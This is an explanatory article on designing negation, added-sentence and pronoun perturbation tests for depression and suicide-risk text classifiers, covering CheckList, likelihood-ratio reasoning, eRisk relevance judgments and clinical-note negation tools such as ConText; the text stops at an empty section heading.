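# Negation, positive-sentence and pronoun tests for mental-health text classifiers, and when the score should change

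## What a screening classifier does and how an edited text can test it

A screening classifier is a model that takes text and returns a number between 0 and 1 for a mental-health condition, symptom or risk, such as depression or suicidal thoughts. The text may be a Reddit post, an interview transcript or a clinician's note from an appointment. Developers hope that these models will find people whom overstretched services miss.

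One way to find out what a model has learned is to change a few words of a text and see how the score changes. For example, if "I feel hopeless" scores 0.9, a tester can check what "I don't feel hopeless" scores. This method takes little effort and has exposed failures that ordinary accuracy figures did not show. However, the tester has to decide beforehand which way the score should move, and in mental health that is often less obvious than it looks.

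### From text to score to label

Many of these classifiers start from a general language model, which developers then train further on texts that carry labels such as "depressed" and "not depressed". The model splits a text into word pieces and converts them into a long list of numbers that depends on the words and their order. A final layer boils the list down to two numbers, *a* for the depressed class and *b* for the other. A standard function called softmax turns the pair into the score:

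score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With *a* = 1.2 and *b* = −0.3, the score is 0.82. The formula does not guarantee that 82 out of 100 people with that score are depressed, even though the score looks like a probability.

To turn a score into a yes-or-no label, the developer picks a cut-off, and the model flags every text that scores above it. Many people use 0.5 by default. *The Divergence Hypothesis* (Hassan, 2026) instead tries values between 0.20 and 0.80 and keeps the one that works best on data outside the training set. The difference between score and label matters for any test that edits a text. With a cut-off of 0.5, one edit can lower the score from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the label, while another can change the label by lowering the score from 0.51 to 0.49.

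Much of the text comes from social media. Manduru and Domeniconi (2026), in *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, estimate a Reddit user's answers to a depression questionnaire from that user's posting history. The DAIC-WOZ collection holds 189 interviews between a participant and "Ellie", an animated interviewer controlled by a person in another room, along with each participant's score on a depression questionnaire. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) looked for signs of depression in transcripts of routine primary care visits. Clinical notes differ from these sources because clinicians write them, not patients, and routinely record symptoms that the patient does *not* have.

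### The PHQ-9 and the BDI-II

Two questionnaires turn up throughout this field, both as a source of labels and as a source of test sentences.

Patients completing the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The symptoms include low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of being better off dead. Total scores range from 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, found that a cut-off of 10 correctly identified 88% of patients with major depression and 88% of those without it.

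The BDI-II (Beck Depression Inventory, second edition) has 21 items. For each item, the respondent picks one of four statements, worth 0 to 3 points, so the total ranges from 0 to 63. *Childhood trauma and treatment outcomes in short-term psychodynamic and cognitive behavioral therapy* gives the usual bands as minimal (0–13), mild (14–19), moderate (20–28) and severe (29–63).

The 88% figures for the PHQ-9 come from interviews with 580 patients, only 41 of whom had major depression. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and Sun, 2021) pooled data from 44,503 people and found similar figures, both 85%, when the comparison was a semistructured diagnostic interview. Choosing a cut-off involves a trade-off, as it does for a classifier. In the 2001 data, raising it from 10 to 15 correctly cleared more of the patients without major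 depression (95%) but caught only 68% of those with it. The severity bands are also a choice. The eRisk shared tasks, which supply the Reddit data that Manduru and Domeniconi use, start "mild" at 10 points on the BDI-II, so a total of 12 is minimal depression on the usual bands but mild depression in the benchmark.

### What a good accuracy figure can hide

Developers normally judge a classifier on held-out data, which are texts from the same collection that they kept back during training. Suppose a model has learned only to give a high score to any text containing a word like "hopeless" or "depressed" and a low score to everything else. How badly would it perform on the held-out texts?

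A classifier can reach fairly high accuracy while ignoring grammar. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025) counted "depressed", "depression" and related words in a set of texts annotated by experts. These words appeared in 73% of the depressed samples and about 22% of the non-depressed ones, so a rule that flags every text containing one would be roughly 75% accurate on an evenly split test set. But the same kind of rule, keyed to "hopeless", would give the same score to "I feel hopeless", "I no longer feel hopeless" and "my brother feels hopeless". A developer can't detect this problem from the accuracy figure alone.

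Real models are more sophisticated than this, but sometimes only slightly. LIWC is a widely used dictionary program that counts words by psychological category, and *Cognitive-Linguistic Indicators of Depression in Online Communities* (2026) points out that "I am sad" and "I am not sad" get similar scores for negative emotion. GPT-OSS, a large open-weight language model, can at least in principle handle a "not". In the primary care transcripts, though, it scored 0.510 on the standard metric, where 1 is perfect, barely above the 0.500 of a simple statistical model using LIWC counts.

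Part of the problem comes from the labels. Hand-labelling is slow, so many datasets automatically label a post as positive if its author once reported a diagnosis, if it contains a keyword, or if it comes from a particular forum. Hassan compared human and automatic labels on 12,906 English posts, using one model with only style features and another with both style and vocabulary features. Adding vocabulary lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by 0.072 on human labels and raised it by 0.020 on automatic ones. One of Hassan's robustness checks fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.092), so the exact size of the gap is somewhat uncertain. The mechanism is plausible, though, because if keywords produced the labels, a keyword model will do well on held-out data labelled the same way.

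In interviews, a classifier can even score well without any of the participant's words. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, trained depression classifiers on only the interviewer's half of the conversation. On ANDROIDS, a collection of interviews with 116 Italian speakers, one of these models reached a macro-F1 of 0.98, while the same architecture reached 0.79 with the participants' words. On the official DAIC-WOZ test set, however, that architecture did better with the participants' words (0.68 against 0.53). In the English-language collections, the interviewer-only models relied on a few questions, such as whether the participant still goes to therapy.

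In *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 recent papers on language technology for mental health and found that half relied only on standard measures such as accuracy or F1.

### CheckList and its three kinds of test

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, an alternative from outside mental health that can test any language model without access to its training data or inner workings. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation or ignoring irrelevant names, and writes up to three types of test for each.

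A *minimum functionality test* checks one ability with a set of simple cases whose labels are known. To test negation in a model that rates the sentiment of customer comments, the tester fills in a template to produce hundreds of sentences such as "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service". All of them are negative, so the model fails each case that it labels as anything else.

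An *invariance test* checks whether the output stays the same after an edit that shouldn't affect it. For example, replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline should not change the predicted sentiment. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the label changed *and* the probability moved by more than 0.1.

A *directional test* changes a text in a way that should move the score in one direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive, and the model fails if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1.

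Novikova and Shkaruta (2022), in *DECK*, later carried all three types over to depression classifiers, with test sentences that they wrote from the PHQ-9.

Invariance and directional tests descend from metamorphic testing, a software engineering method that Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) devised in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose answers are hard to check. Suppose a program calculates that the shortest route between two points in a large network has a length of 34. Checking this by hand is impractical, but a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. The shortest distance must be the same in both directions, so if the second answer isn't 34, the tester knows the program has a bug without knowing the true distance.

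The same trick works on a classifier. Write *f*(*x*) for the score of the original text, *f*(*x′*) for the score of the edited one, and allow a tolerance of 0.1. In terms of scores alone, the pass rules look like this:

- invariance: |*f*(*x′*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ 0.1
- directional, where the score should not rise: *f*(*x′*) ≤ *f*(*x*) + 0.1

The correct label for *x* appears in neither line. That is why these two types of test need no labelled data and can run on any pile of raw posts, which is a real convenience in a field where expert labels are expensive and patient records are hard to share. (Minimum functionality tests do need labels, but the person who writes the template supplies them.)

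A broken classifier that returns 0.5 for every text passes both of the rules above, so a pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. The relation being tested also has to be true. Chen and colleagues note that swapping the endpoints is not a valid test in a network of one-way streets, where the two distances can legitimately differ. A tester who missed that would report bugs in a correct program, and anyone who edits a text about depression runs the same risk.

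### What CheckList found on negation

Ribeiro and colleagues tried CheckList on three commercial sentiment services, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had learned sentiment from film reviews. Negation was a disaster. These are the percentages of test sentences that each model got wrong:

| Test sentence (example) | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
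|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

The figures date from November 2019, with similar results the following April, so they can't be used to judge current systems. Their contrast with the ordinary test scores is still relevant. On the held-out film reviews that contained a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. Unlike the template sentences, most of those reviews presumably offered plenty of other clues, so the models rarely needed the "not".

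Microsoft's team already had its own benchmarks for negation, but in about five hours with CheckList it still found many bugs it hadn't known about.

In the same experiment, when the testers added a positive phrase such as "You are extraordinary." to a tweet, the sentiment score fell by more than 0.1 in about 12% of cases for both Microsoft's and Google's models. When a sentence set the author's opinion against somebody else's ("Some people hate you, but I think you are exceptional"), the five models got between 30% and 68% of cases wrong. The sentiment models thus had trouble with reversed statements, added positive remarks and identifying whose feelings were at issue, all of which come up often when people write about their mental health.

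### One post, three edits

A depression classifier might give a score of 0.85 to the post "I feel hopeless about the future. I've barely slept this month." Here are three small edits, or perturbations.

| Edit | Text after the edit |
|---|---|
| Reverse a symptom statement | I don't feel hopeless about the future. I've barely slept this month. |
| Add a positive sentence | I feel hopeless about the future. I've barely slept this month. I had a lovely lunch with my sister today. |
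| Change the pronoun | She feels hopeless about the future. She's barely slept this month. |

It seems clear that the score should fall after the reversal, but not how far, because the post still describes a sleepless month. It is also unclear whether the score should end up lower than it would for a post that never mentioned hopelessness.

The sentence about lunch is harder to judge. A patient can score 2 out of 3 on a PHQ-9 item for a symptom that is present on "more than half the days", which leaves room for some good days. Should the classifier's score stay at 0.85, or is a small drop reasonable? If a small drop is reasonable, how large a drop counts as a failure?

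With the changed pronoun, the post is no longer about its writer. Manduru and Domeniconi try to exclude such text because it isn't evidence about the user. This is hard to do, and their system at first counted "they get really violent" as a sign of agitation in a user who was describing children at a clinic. If a user's posts contain no evidence about a symptom, they leave that item blank rather than scoring it zero. A classifier that must return a number for every post can't do this. The right score for the changed post could be nearly 0, or whatever the classifier would give a post about the weather. It could also be the same as before, if the classifier is meant to detect any mention of hopelessness, no matter whose.

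## Deciding what the score measures before deciding how it should move

Any of those scores for the changed post could be the right one, because two classifiers can read the same text and estimate different things. The thing that a developer wants the score to estimate is its *target*, and "depression classifier" is a loose name that covers at least five of them. For the post about hopelessness and a sleepless month, they correspond to these questions:

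- What the text asserts about a symptom: does the post state that its writer feels hopeless?
- The writer's present state: is this person depressed now, whatever the post states?
- A diagnosis or self-reported group: does this person belong to the group of people who have, or report, a diagnosis of depression?
- Relevance to a symptom: does the post give any information about the writer's hopelessness, for or against?
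- Future risk: will this person attempt suicide within a year, for example?

The table shows how a correct score should move from its value for the original post.

| Target | Reverse "I feel hopeless" | Add "I had a lovely lunch" | Change "I" to "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion of hopelessness | Large fall, to nearly 0 | No change | Large fall, to nearly 0 |
| Present state | Clear fall, perhaps not below a post that never mentions hopelessness | Small fall or no change | Clear fall, towards the base rate |
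| Diagnosis or group | Small fall | Little or no change | Small fall, towards the base rate |
| Relevance to hopelessness | No change | No change | Large fall, to nearly 0 |
| Future risk | Probably a fall, of uncertain size | Uncertain, probably small | Probably a fall, towards the base rate |

The first row assumes that the developer cares who has the symptom (the *experiencer*), not just whether the text mentions hopelessness.

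For assertion and relevance, a careful reader can usually tell the right answer from the sentence. The other three targets are facts about a person, and the text is only evidence for them, so how the score should move depends on what kinds of people tend to write each sentence.

### Working out the movement from odds

Write *Y* for the fact in question, such as "the writer is depressed now". An ideal score is P(*Y* | text), the probability of *Y* given the text. Bayes' rule gives this probability most simply in terms of odds, where a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*):

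odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | *Y*) / P(text | not *Y*)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how much more often people with *Y* write such a text than people without it. A ratio above 1 raises the probability, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Here is an invented example. A thousand people write one post each, and 100 of them are depressed, so the base rate is 10%.

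| What the post contains | Depressed writers (of 100) | Other writers (of 900) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel hopeless" | 20 | 45 | 4 | 30.8% |
| "I don't feel hopeless" | 3 | 18 | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| A symptom-free statement ("I had a lovely lunch") | 14 | 180 | 0.7 | 7.2% |
| None of these | 63 | 657 | 0.86 | 8.8% |

Before we read anything, the odds that a writer is depressed are 100 to 900, or 1/9. Depressed people write "I feel hopeless" 20% of the time and others 5% of the time, a ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or 30.8%. The same steps give 14.3% for the denial, which has a ratio of 1.5, and 7.2% for the symptom-free statement, which has a ratio of 0.7.

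The denial scores less than half as much as the assertion, as one would hope. But it also scores higher than silence and the base rate, because depressed people in the example deny hopelessness slightly more often than others do (3% against 2%). This is plausible because few people say they don't feel hopeless unless something has raised the subject, such as a bad month or a worried friend. Data would be needed to show whether real denials work this way, and the answer may differ between symptoms, though clinicians already know not to take a denial of suicidal thoughts as proof of safety.

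So a directional test that expects the score to fall after a reversal is safe as long as the denial has a lower ratio than the assertion. A test that expects the reversed post to score below a neutral post needs a much stronger assumption, and a tester who makes it without evidence may report bugs in a correct model.

Requiring the label to change is also risky. Developers often train on collections in which half the texts are positive. With a base rate of 50% and the same ratios, the assertion scores 80%, the denial 60% and the symptom-free statement 41%. At a cut-off of 0.5, a correct classifier would still flag the person who wrote "I don't feel hopeless". Changing the assertion to the denial multiplies the odds by 1.5/4, or 0.375, at either base rate, but only a test that compares scores would detect the fall.

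Adding the lunch sentence to a post that already scores 0.85 would lower the odds from 5.67 to 3.97, and the score to 0.80, if the sentence's ratio were still 0.7. However, the ratio should now be measured among people who have already written about hopelessness and a sleepless month. Depressed and non-depressed people in that group might mention a nice lunch equally often, in which case the score shouldn't change. Multiplying the ratios of separate sentences is valid only if the sentences are independent evidence, and sentences in one post rarely are.

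Even a positive statement about the writer's own mood is imperfect evidence. *The Topology of Recovery* (2026) identified people in online mental health communities who began to use phrases such as "I'm feeling better" late in their posting history. These phrases agreed only moderately with behavioural signs of improvement, such as posting less often (Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The behavioural signs are crude, since people stop posting for many reasons, so the disagreement doesn't show that the writers were wrong about themselves. But a developer can't treat saying "I'm feeling better" and being better as the same label.

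After the pronoun change, "She feels hopeless" is weak evidence about the person who typed it, so its ratio is close to 1 and the score should return to roughly the base rate. A score near 0 would imply that people who write about a hopeless friend are almost never depressed, which is hard to believe.

### The eRisk sentence task, where reversal should change nothing

If a score measures relevance, negation should affect it differently from how most people expect. From 2023 to 2025, the eRisk competition, a large public benchmark, asked research teams to rank Reddit sentences by their relevance to each of the 21 symptoms in the BDI-II. The first year's collection held 3.8 million sentences from 3,107 users.

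A sentence counts as relevant if it tells the reader something about the writer's own state with respect to the symptom. Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2023*, stress that good news qualifies, so "I feel quite happy lately" is relevant to Sadness. Their guidelines for the human assessors include these examples for Loss of Energy:

| Sentence | Relevant? |
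|---|---|
| "I feel more tired than usual" | Yes |
| "I have just recharged my batteries" | Yes |
| "My sister has no energy at all" | No, because it isn't about the writer |
| "I am totally lonely" | No, because it isn't about energy |

In the BDI-II questionnaire, the 0-point statement for an item is often a denial, such as "I do not feel sad" for Sadness. A system that looks for evidence of how a person would answer an item therefore needs to find denials as well as complaints.

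For a relevance classifier, reversing a symptom statement calls for an invariance test. The score should stay the same when "I have no energy" becomes "I have plenty of energy", and a model whose score drops sharply has failed. Changing "I" to "my sister" should make the score drop sharply. A tester who applied the rules for a model of present state would expect the wrong result for the reversal, but the right direction of change for the pronoun.

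The definition of relevance has been stable. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) repeats it with the same example about happiness. The organisers moved from depression to ADHD for 2026, but CLEF's *eRisk* page still defines relevance as holding "irrespective of polarity or stance".

*Semantic Retrieval of BDI Symptoms in User Writings* (Munz, Aharon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competing system that uses a language model to score each sentence by its highest similarity to any of the four BDI-II statements for a symptom. For Sadness, "I feel vaguely sad all the time" gets 0.920 and "I'm not sad or depressed right now" gets 0.887. Both scores are correct as measures of relevance, but if a developer used the second as a depression score, it would raise an alarm about someone who had just denied being sad.

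The four separate similarities preserve the direction. The denial reaches 0.887 against "I do not feel sad" but no more than 0.388 against the other three statements. Taking the maximum discards this information, which is fine for a search engine but dangerous for a screening tool.

Requiring the sentence to be about its writer is harder. When Munz and colleagues limited one of their systems to sentences with a first-person pronoun, the share of relevant sentences among its top ten rose from 0.652 to 0.767. But of the five systems they entered, the one with neither this filter nor expanded queries had the best average precision, which takes in the whole ranking (0.240, against 0.227 for the filtered one). In *SonUIT eRisk2025*, Nguyen and Dang (2025) report that a similar filter lowered average precision from 0.343 to 0.285 on the 2024 data and raised it from 0.283 to 0.334 on the 2025 data.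 They removed punctuation and capital letters in the same step, so it isn't clear how much of either change came from the pronouns. First-person pronouns are also only a rough guide to whose experience a sentence describes, because "Zero energy again today" has none and "I think my sister is exhausted" has two.

### How well people agree about relevance

A test can't be stricter than the judgments it is based on. In *DepreSym*, Pérez, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues (2025) turned the 2023 eRisk judgments into a dataset of 21,580 sentences. A sentence had to be on topic and also give explicit information about the individual's condition. A psychologist and two computer scientists (a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student) each judged every sentence.

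Agreement was low on the first attempt, with a median kappa of 0.38 between pairs of assessors on the first three symptoms. After a meeting to resolve ambiguities, and after the "undecided" option was removed, the assessors judged the same sentences again and reached 0.55. Over all 21 symptoms, kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.65. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among all three assessors at once, was 0.60, below the usual threshold of 0.667 for reliable labels.

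At least two assessors called 4,531 of the sentences relevant, but all three agreed on only 2,471, or about 55% of those. Judging sentences in isolation might explain some of the disagreement, but the share was still only 56% in 2025, when the eRisk assessors also saw the sentences before and after. The comparison is weak because the two years used different sentences, but it gives little reason to think that a bit of context solves the problem. An invariance test for relevance would do better to start from sentences on which all three assessors agreed, because otherwise a "failure" may just be a case on which people also disagree.

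Pérez and colleagues also gave the assessors' instructions to three language models from around 2023: ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna.

| Model | Unanimously relevant sentences it found | Other sentences it correctly rejected | Kappa with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 95% | 51% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 75% | 0.57 |
| Vicuna | 87% | 46% | 0.22 |

The models rarely missed a relevant sentence, but they accepted too many irrelevant ones. Of the 7,051 sentences that GPT-4 labelled relevant, a human majority agreed on 56%. Pérez and colleagues attribute this to the second half of the definition, since recognising a topic is easier than recognising that a sentence reveals its writer's condition. For example, "Low electrolytes can cause a person to feel low on energy" is on topic but gives no information about the writer.

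As an assessor, GPT-4 had a kappa of 0.52 to 0.54 with the individual humans, only a little below the humans' kappa with one another, and when it rejected a sentence it was nearly always right. Pérez and colleagues therefore suggest using such a model to discard irrelevant sentences and leaving the rest to people, which would have saved about 68% of the human work. Current models are far better, so these percentages are mostly of historical interest. But asking a language model to label edited sentences is still risky, because a model that overlooks the experiencer will approve the wrong answer to a pronoun test.

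### Denial, doubt and history in hospital notes

Clinical notes add another step between what the text asserts and the patient's state, because the clinician is usually reporting what the patient said. "Denies suicidal thoughts" clearly records the patient's answer, but it is less clear evidence of what the patient thinks, particularly since some professionals phrase the question in a way that invites a "no", according to research cited in *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026).

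Garg and colleagues re-examined ScAN, a public dataset about suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. Rawat, Kovaly and colleagues (2022) built it from 12,759 notes from 697 stays at a Boston hospital. A trained annotator marked each passage about suicidal thoughts as positive or negative, and each passage about an attempt as positive, negative or unsure. "Negative" for an attempt means the note rules one out, for example by describing an overdose as accidental. "Unsure" means it is unclear from the notes whether the patient intended to die. A senior physician checked 330 notes and agreed with 85% of the sentence-level labels.

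Before training their own classifier, Rawat and colleagues merged "negative" with "unsure" because there were only 170 negative annotations for attempts, too few to learn from. The experts they consulted also pointed out that both groups of patients generally go home after the stay, because there is no solid evidence of an attempt. But the merged class also includes 2,738 unsure annotations, so about 94% of it expresses doubt.

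Suppose a tester changes "this was a suicide attempt" to "this was not a suicide attempt". The expected output is the merged class, which is also the expected output for "it is unclear whether this was a suicide attempt". A model could therefore pass the reversal test without having learned to distinguish ruling something out from not knowing, a distinction that matters enormously to a clinician.

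Garg and colleagues measured how the wording varies within each label. They searched 15,585 annotated passages for negation words such as "no", "denies" and "without", and for signs that a passage was about the past, such as "history of".

| Label in ScAN | Passages | With negation | With historical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts present | 897 | 7.0% | 27.8% |
| Suicidal thoughts absent | 554 | 65.2% | 16.1% |
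| Attempt, annotator unsure | 2,237 | 6.8% | 19.3% |
| All attempt passages | 14,048 | 5.8% | 13.2% |

The "unsure" passages contain negation about as rarely as the passages that affirm suicidal thoughts, and about a tenth as often as the passages that deny them, so at least in wording they don't resemble denials. About a third of the passages in the "absent" row contain none of the listed negation words, so a negation test that inserts "denies" covers only the most common way of recording an absence.

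These percentages depend on the method. Matching words against a list doesn't show whether "no" applies to the suicidal thoughts or to something else in the neighbouring sentences. Garg and colleagues also ran ConText, a rule-based program designed to identify what negating and historical words apply to. It found negation in 11.8% of the "present" passages and 57.2% of the "absent" ones, so negation was still much more common in the "absent" passages. But it found historical wording in 12.5% of the "present" passages, less than half the figure from the word list.

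Whichever figure is more accurate, some patients are labeled "present" because of a passage about their past. Garg and colleagues predict that classifiers trained on such labels will flag old episodes as current, which seems likely, but they did not train a classifier to test this.

None of these labels is a forecast. Garg and colleagues cite systematic reviews in which models that predict suicide did only marginally better than chance, so a single sentence presumably has a modest likelihood ratio for suicide. Even a large ratio would change the score very little. Rawat and colleagues give the US suicide rate for 2018 as 14.2 per 100,000 people. At that rate, a statement with a ratio of 4 would raise an accurate score from about 0.00014 to 0.00057. A test with CheckList's tolerance of 0.1 could not distinguish a model that ignored the statement from one that handled it perfectly. For rare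 outcomes, a tester has to compare odds, which in this case quadruple.

### One label for years of posts

In social media datasets built from self-reported diagnoses, every post by the same person carries the same label.

Automatic matching can find self-reported diagnoses accurately. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021) checked 100 people it had matched by a self-reported diagnosis of bipolar disorder and found three mistakes. It is harder to tell whether the diagnosis describes the person now. *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through Social Media Text* (2022) accepted only about 20% of nearly 1,000 English-language Twitter users as genuine ongoing cases. It required a recent diagnosis and excluded jokes, song lyrics, doubtful diagnoses and statements about other people's depression.

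In *RSDD-Time*, MacAvaney, Desmet and colleagues (2018) annotated 598 Reddit posts in which someone reported a depression diagnosis, marking whether the condition was current or past. It was current or probably current in 318 posts and past or probably past in 55. The annotators couldn't tell in the other 225. Agreement was moderate (kappa 0.41), which is understandable because they saw only 300 characters on either side of the diagnosis. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) recommend that datasets of this kind record the date of each diagnosis and any other psychiatric conditions.

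Even when a user's diagnosis is accurate and current, the label covers a lot of text. The eRisk 2025 early-detection task labels whole users, and the 102 people in its depression group each took part in an average of 398 discussion threads over about four and a half years. Some of what they wrote will be about unrelated topics such as football. *Examining the Role of Mood Patterns in Predicting Self-Reported Depressive symptoms* (2020) also points out that a single post probably reflects an emotion at the time of writing more than a lasting mood.

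If we change "I feel hopeless" to "I don't feel hopeless" in one of those posts, whether the score should change depends on what it measures. A screening classifier will be used on strangers, so its score should estimate how likely a diagnosis is for someone who writes such a post, and that probability can change with the wording. If the score instead measured the original user's diagnosis, it should stay the same, because the edit doesn't alter that diagnosis. The user's "depression" label can't tell us the right score for the edited post, because the user never wrote it.

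The odds calculation shows why the score should at least move less when it measures diagnosis than when it measures present state. Suppose half the people in the diagnosed group are depressed now, roughly the share of clearly or probably current cases that MacAvaney and colleagues found, and the other half write like everyone else. In the invented example, 20% of currently depressed people and 5% of others write "I feel hopeless". In the diagnosed group as a whole, 12.5% therefore write it, and the ratio drops from 4 to 2.5. For the denial, the ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.25.

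With a base rate of 10%, reversing the statement should lower a score for present state from 30.8% to 14.3%, a fall of 16.5 points. It should lower a score for membership of the diagnosed group from 21.7% to 12.2%, a fall of 9.5 points. A test that requires a fall of more than 10 points would therefore pass a model that correctly scores present state but fail one that correctly scores group membership.

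A tester can't choose a pass rule for an edited post from the user's label alone. If the target is an assertion or relevance, people can read the edited post and judge it. If the target is a diagnosis, the tester needs data from many users to estimate how often people with and without the diagnosis write sentences like the edited one.

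## Reversing a symptom statement

Reversal should be the easiest of the three edits to judge when the new sentence means the opposite of the original. For most targets, the score should fall when adding one word turns "I feel hopeless" into "I don't feel hopeless". But a script that inserts "not" into real posts also produces many sentences that don't mean the opposite, and a model that barely changes its score for those may be right.

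### Building a reversal

The tester first has to find every statement of the symptom in the text. If a post contains "I feel sad most days" and later "the sadness never really lifts", reversing only the first sentence makes the post contradict itself, so it has no clear correct score.

There are then three common ways to reverse the statement:

| Method | "I feel sad most days" becomes | Meaning of the new sentence |
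|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" | "I don't feel sad most days" | Unclear: the writer may be sad on some days or on hardly any |
| Use an opposite | "I feel cheerful most days" | The writer is in a good mood, which is more than not being sad |
| Deny the symptom explicitly | "I haven't been feeling sad" | The writer has not been sad lately |

An explicit denial is usually the best choice because it removes the symptom and adds nothing else. If "sad" is replaced with its opposite, "cheerful", a large fall in the score could come from the added word rather than from the loss of "sad".

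Real denials also tend to be short. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression*, asked 305 adults in Hong Kong whether they had recently thought that life was not worth living. The 236 who reported no suicidal thoughts answered in about 8 words on average, compared with 49 in the low-risk group and 26 in the high-risk group. If a tester turns a 40-word complaint into a 40-word denial, the result doesn't look much like what a patient would say, and the model may react to that.

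The next step is to check the *scope* of the negation, the part of the sentence it applies to. In "I don't feel tired because of work", the "not" could apply to the tiredness or only to its cause, in which case the writer is still tired.

Finally, people should confirm that the meaning has reversed. For *FLUKE*, a set of tests that make small linguistic edits to existing data, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite texts with five kinds of negation, from a plain "not" to "seldom" and "not unafraid". Paid annotators rejected any edit that didn't follow the instructions or didn't read naturally, which left 73% of the negations. Annotators then labelled the remaining texts without seeing the original labels. Among sentences from film reviews, only 53% of the negations had switched the label between positive and negative. At those rates, a tester would have to draft about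 260 edits to get 100 that flip the label.

The other 47% don't turn the text into its opposite, but they may be valid negations. The negation may be partial, or other words may determine the sentiment. A directional test can still use some of them because it requires only the expected direction of the score change. To establish that direction, annotators should see both versions and say which one describes the more severe symptom.

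### Sentences that defeat a simple script

Many symptom statements are already negative, such as "I don't enjoy anything", "I can't sleep" and "I have no energy". To reverse one, the tester has to remove the negation. Deleting "don't" from the first gives "I enjoy anything", which is ungrammatical, so the reversal has to be something like "I enjoy some things".

A model that lowers its score whenever "not" appears would pass every test that inserts one. It would fail on these sentences, because their scores should fall when the negation is removed. A test set that only inserts negations therefore can't distinguish this model from one that handles grammar properly.

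Opposites often have a middle ground. Somebody who is "not sad" may just be fine, whereas most people would take "I'm not happy" as a complaint. Testers therefore shouldn't expect "I'm not sad" to score the same as "I'm happy", or "I'm not happy" the same as "I'm sad". For a model of present state, the safest expectation is that "I'm happy" scores lowest, then "I'm not sad", then "I'm not happy", with "I'm sad" highest.

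Double negatives are hard to interpret. "I'm not unhappy" is weaker than "I'm happy", even though the two negatives should cancel out. "I don't feel nothing" means "I feel something" in standard English but "I feel nothing" in some dialects. Most testers would do better to leave such sentences out of the main set.

Reversing a past-tense statement may change nothing about the present. "I didn't feel hopeless last year" gives almost no information about how the writer feels today, so a score for present state should barely change. A writer who says "I no longer feel hopeless" denies having the symptom now but implies having had it before, so the statement should lower a score for present state much more than a score for ever having had a diagnosis.

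A fairly high score is reasonable for "I'm not sad, but I can't get out of bed", because the second half describes another possible sign of depression. The sentence is also hard to pair with a matching assertion. "I'm sad, but I can't get out of bed" makes no sense, so the tester has to replace "but" with "and", and the pair no longer differs only in the negation. Splitting the text into two sentences avoids this second difference.

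Some sentences contain a "not" that doesn't deny the symptom. "I'm not just sad, I'm exhausted" asserts both sadness and exhaustion. It is a good test of whether the model mistakes "not" for a denial, as long as the tester doesn't label the sentence as one.

### How ConText finds negation, time and experiencer

Developers of clinical software have worked on these problems for more than twenty years, mostly with lists of words. One widely used example is ConText, the rule-based program that Garg and colleagues ran on hospital notes. According to *ContextD*, a paper on a Dutch version, ConText takes a clinical condition that an earlier step found in the text and labels it by default as not negated, recent, and belonging to the patient. It then searches the sentence for trigger terms that change a default.

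A negation trigger before the condition, such as "no signs of", applies to the rest of the sentence. A trigger after the condition, such as "ruled out", applies back to the start of the sentence. A termination term such as "but" ends the scope early. Another list contains pseudo-triggers, such as "no increase", which include a negative word but don't negate the condition.

Take this invented note: "Denies low mood but has had poor sleep. Mother has a history of depression. Panic attacks ruled out." With suitable word lists, the rules give:

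| Condition | Relevant terms | Negated? | Time | Experiencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mood | "denies", cut short by "but" | Yes | Recent | Patient |
| Poor sleep | None | No | Recent | Patient |
| Depression | "mother", "history of" | No | Historical | Someone else |
| Panic attacks | "ruled out" | Yes | Recent | Patient |

If "but" were missing from the termination list, the program would also mark the poor sleep as denied. In *Identifying Suicidal Adolescents from Mental Health Records Using Natural Language Processing*, Velupillai, Epstein and colleagues (2019) give the more serious example of a patient who denies wanting to die *but* has had suicidal thoughts. They started from published word lists and had to add "doesn't" and "never", which even the best list lacked.

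A tester can run rules like these over a batch of reversals as a quick first check. If ConText doesn't mark the symptom as negated, either the edit or the word list needs review. The rules can't replace the human check, because they match particular words and would miss a denial such as "my mood has been fine".

### A negation detector for mentions of suicide

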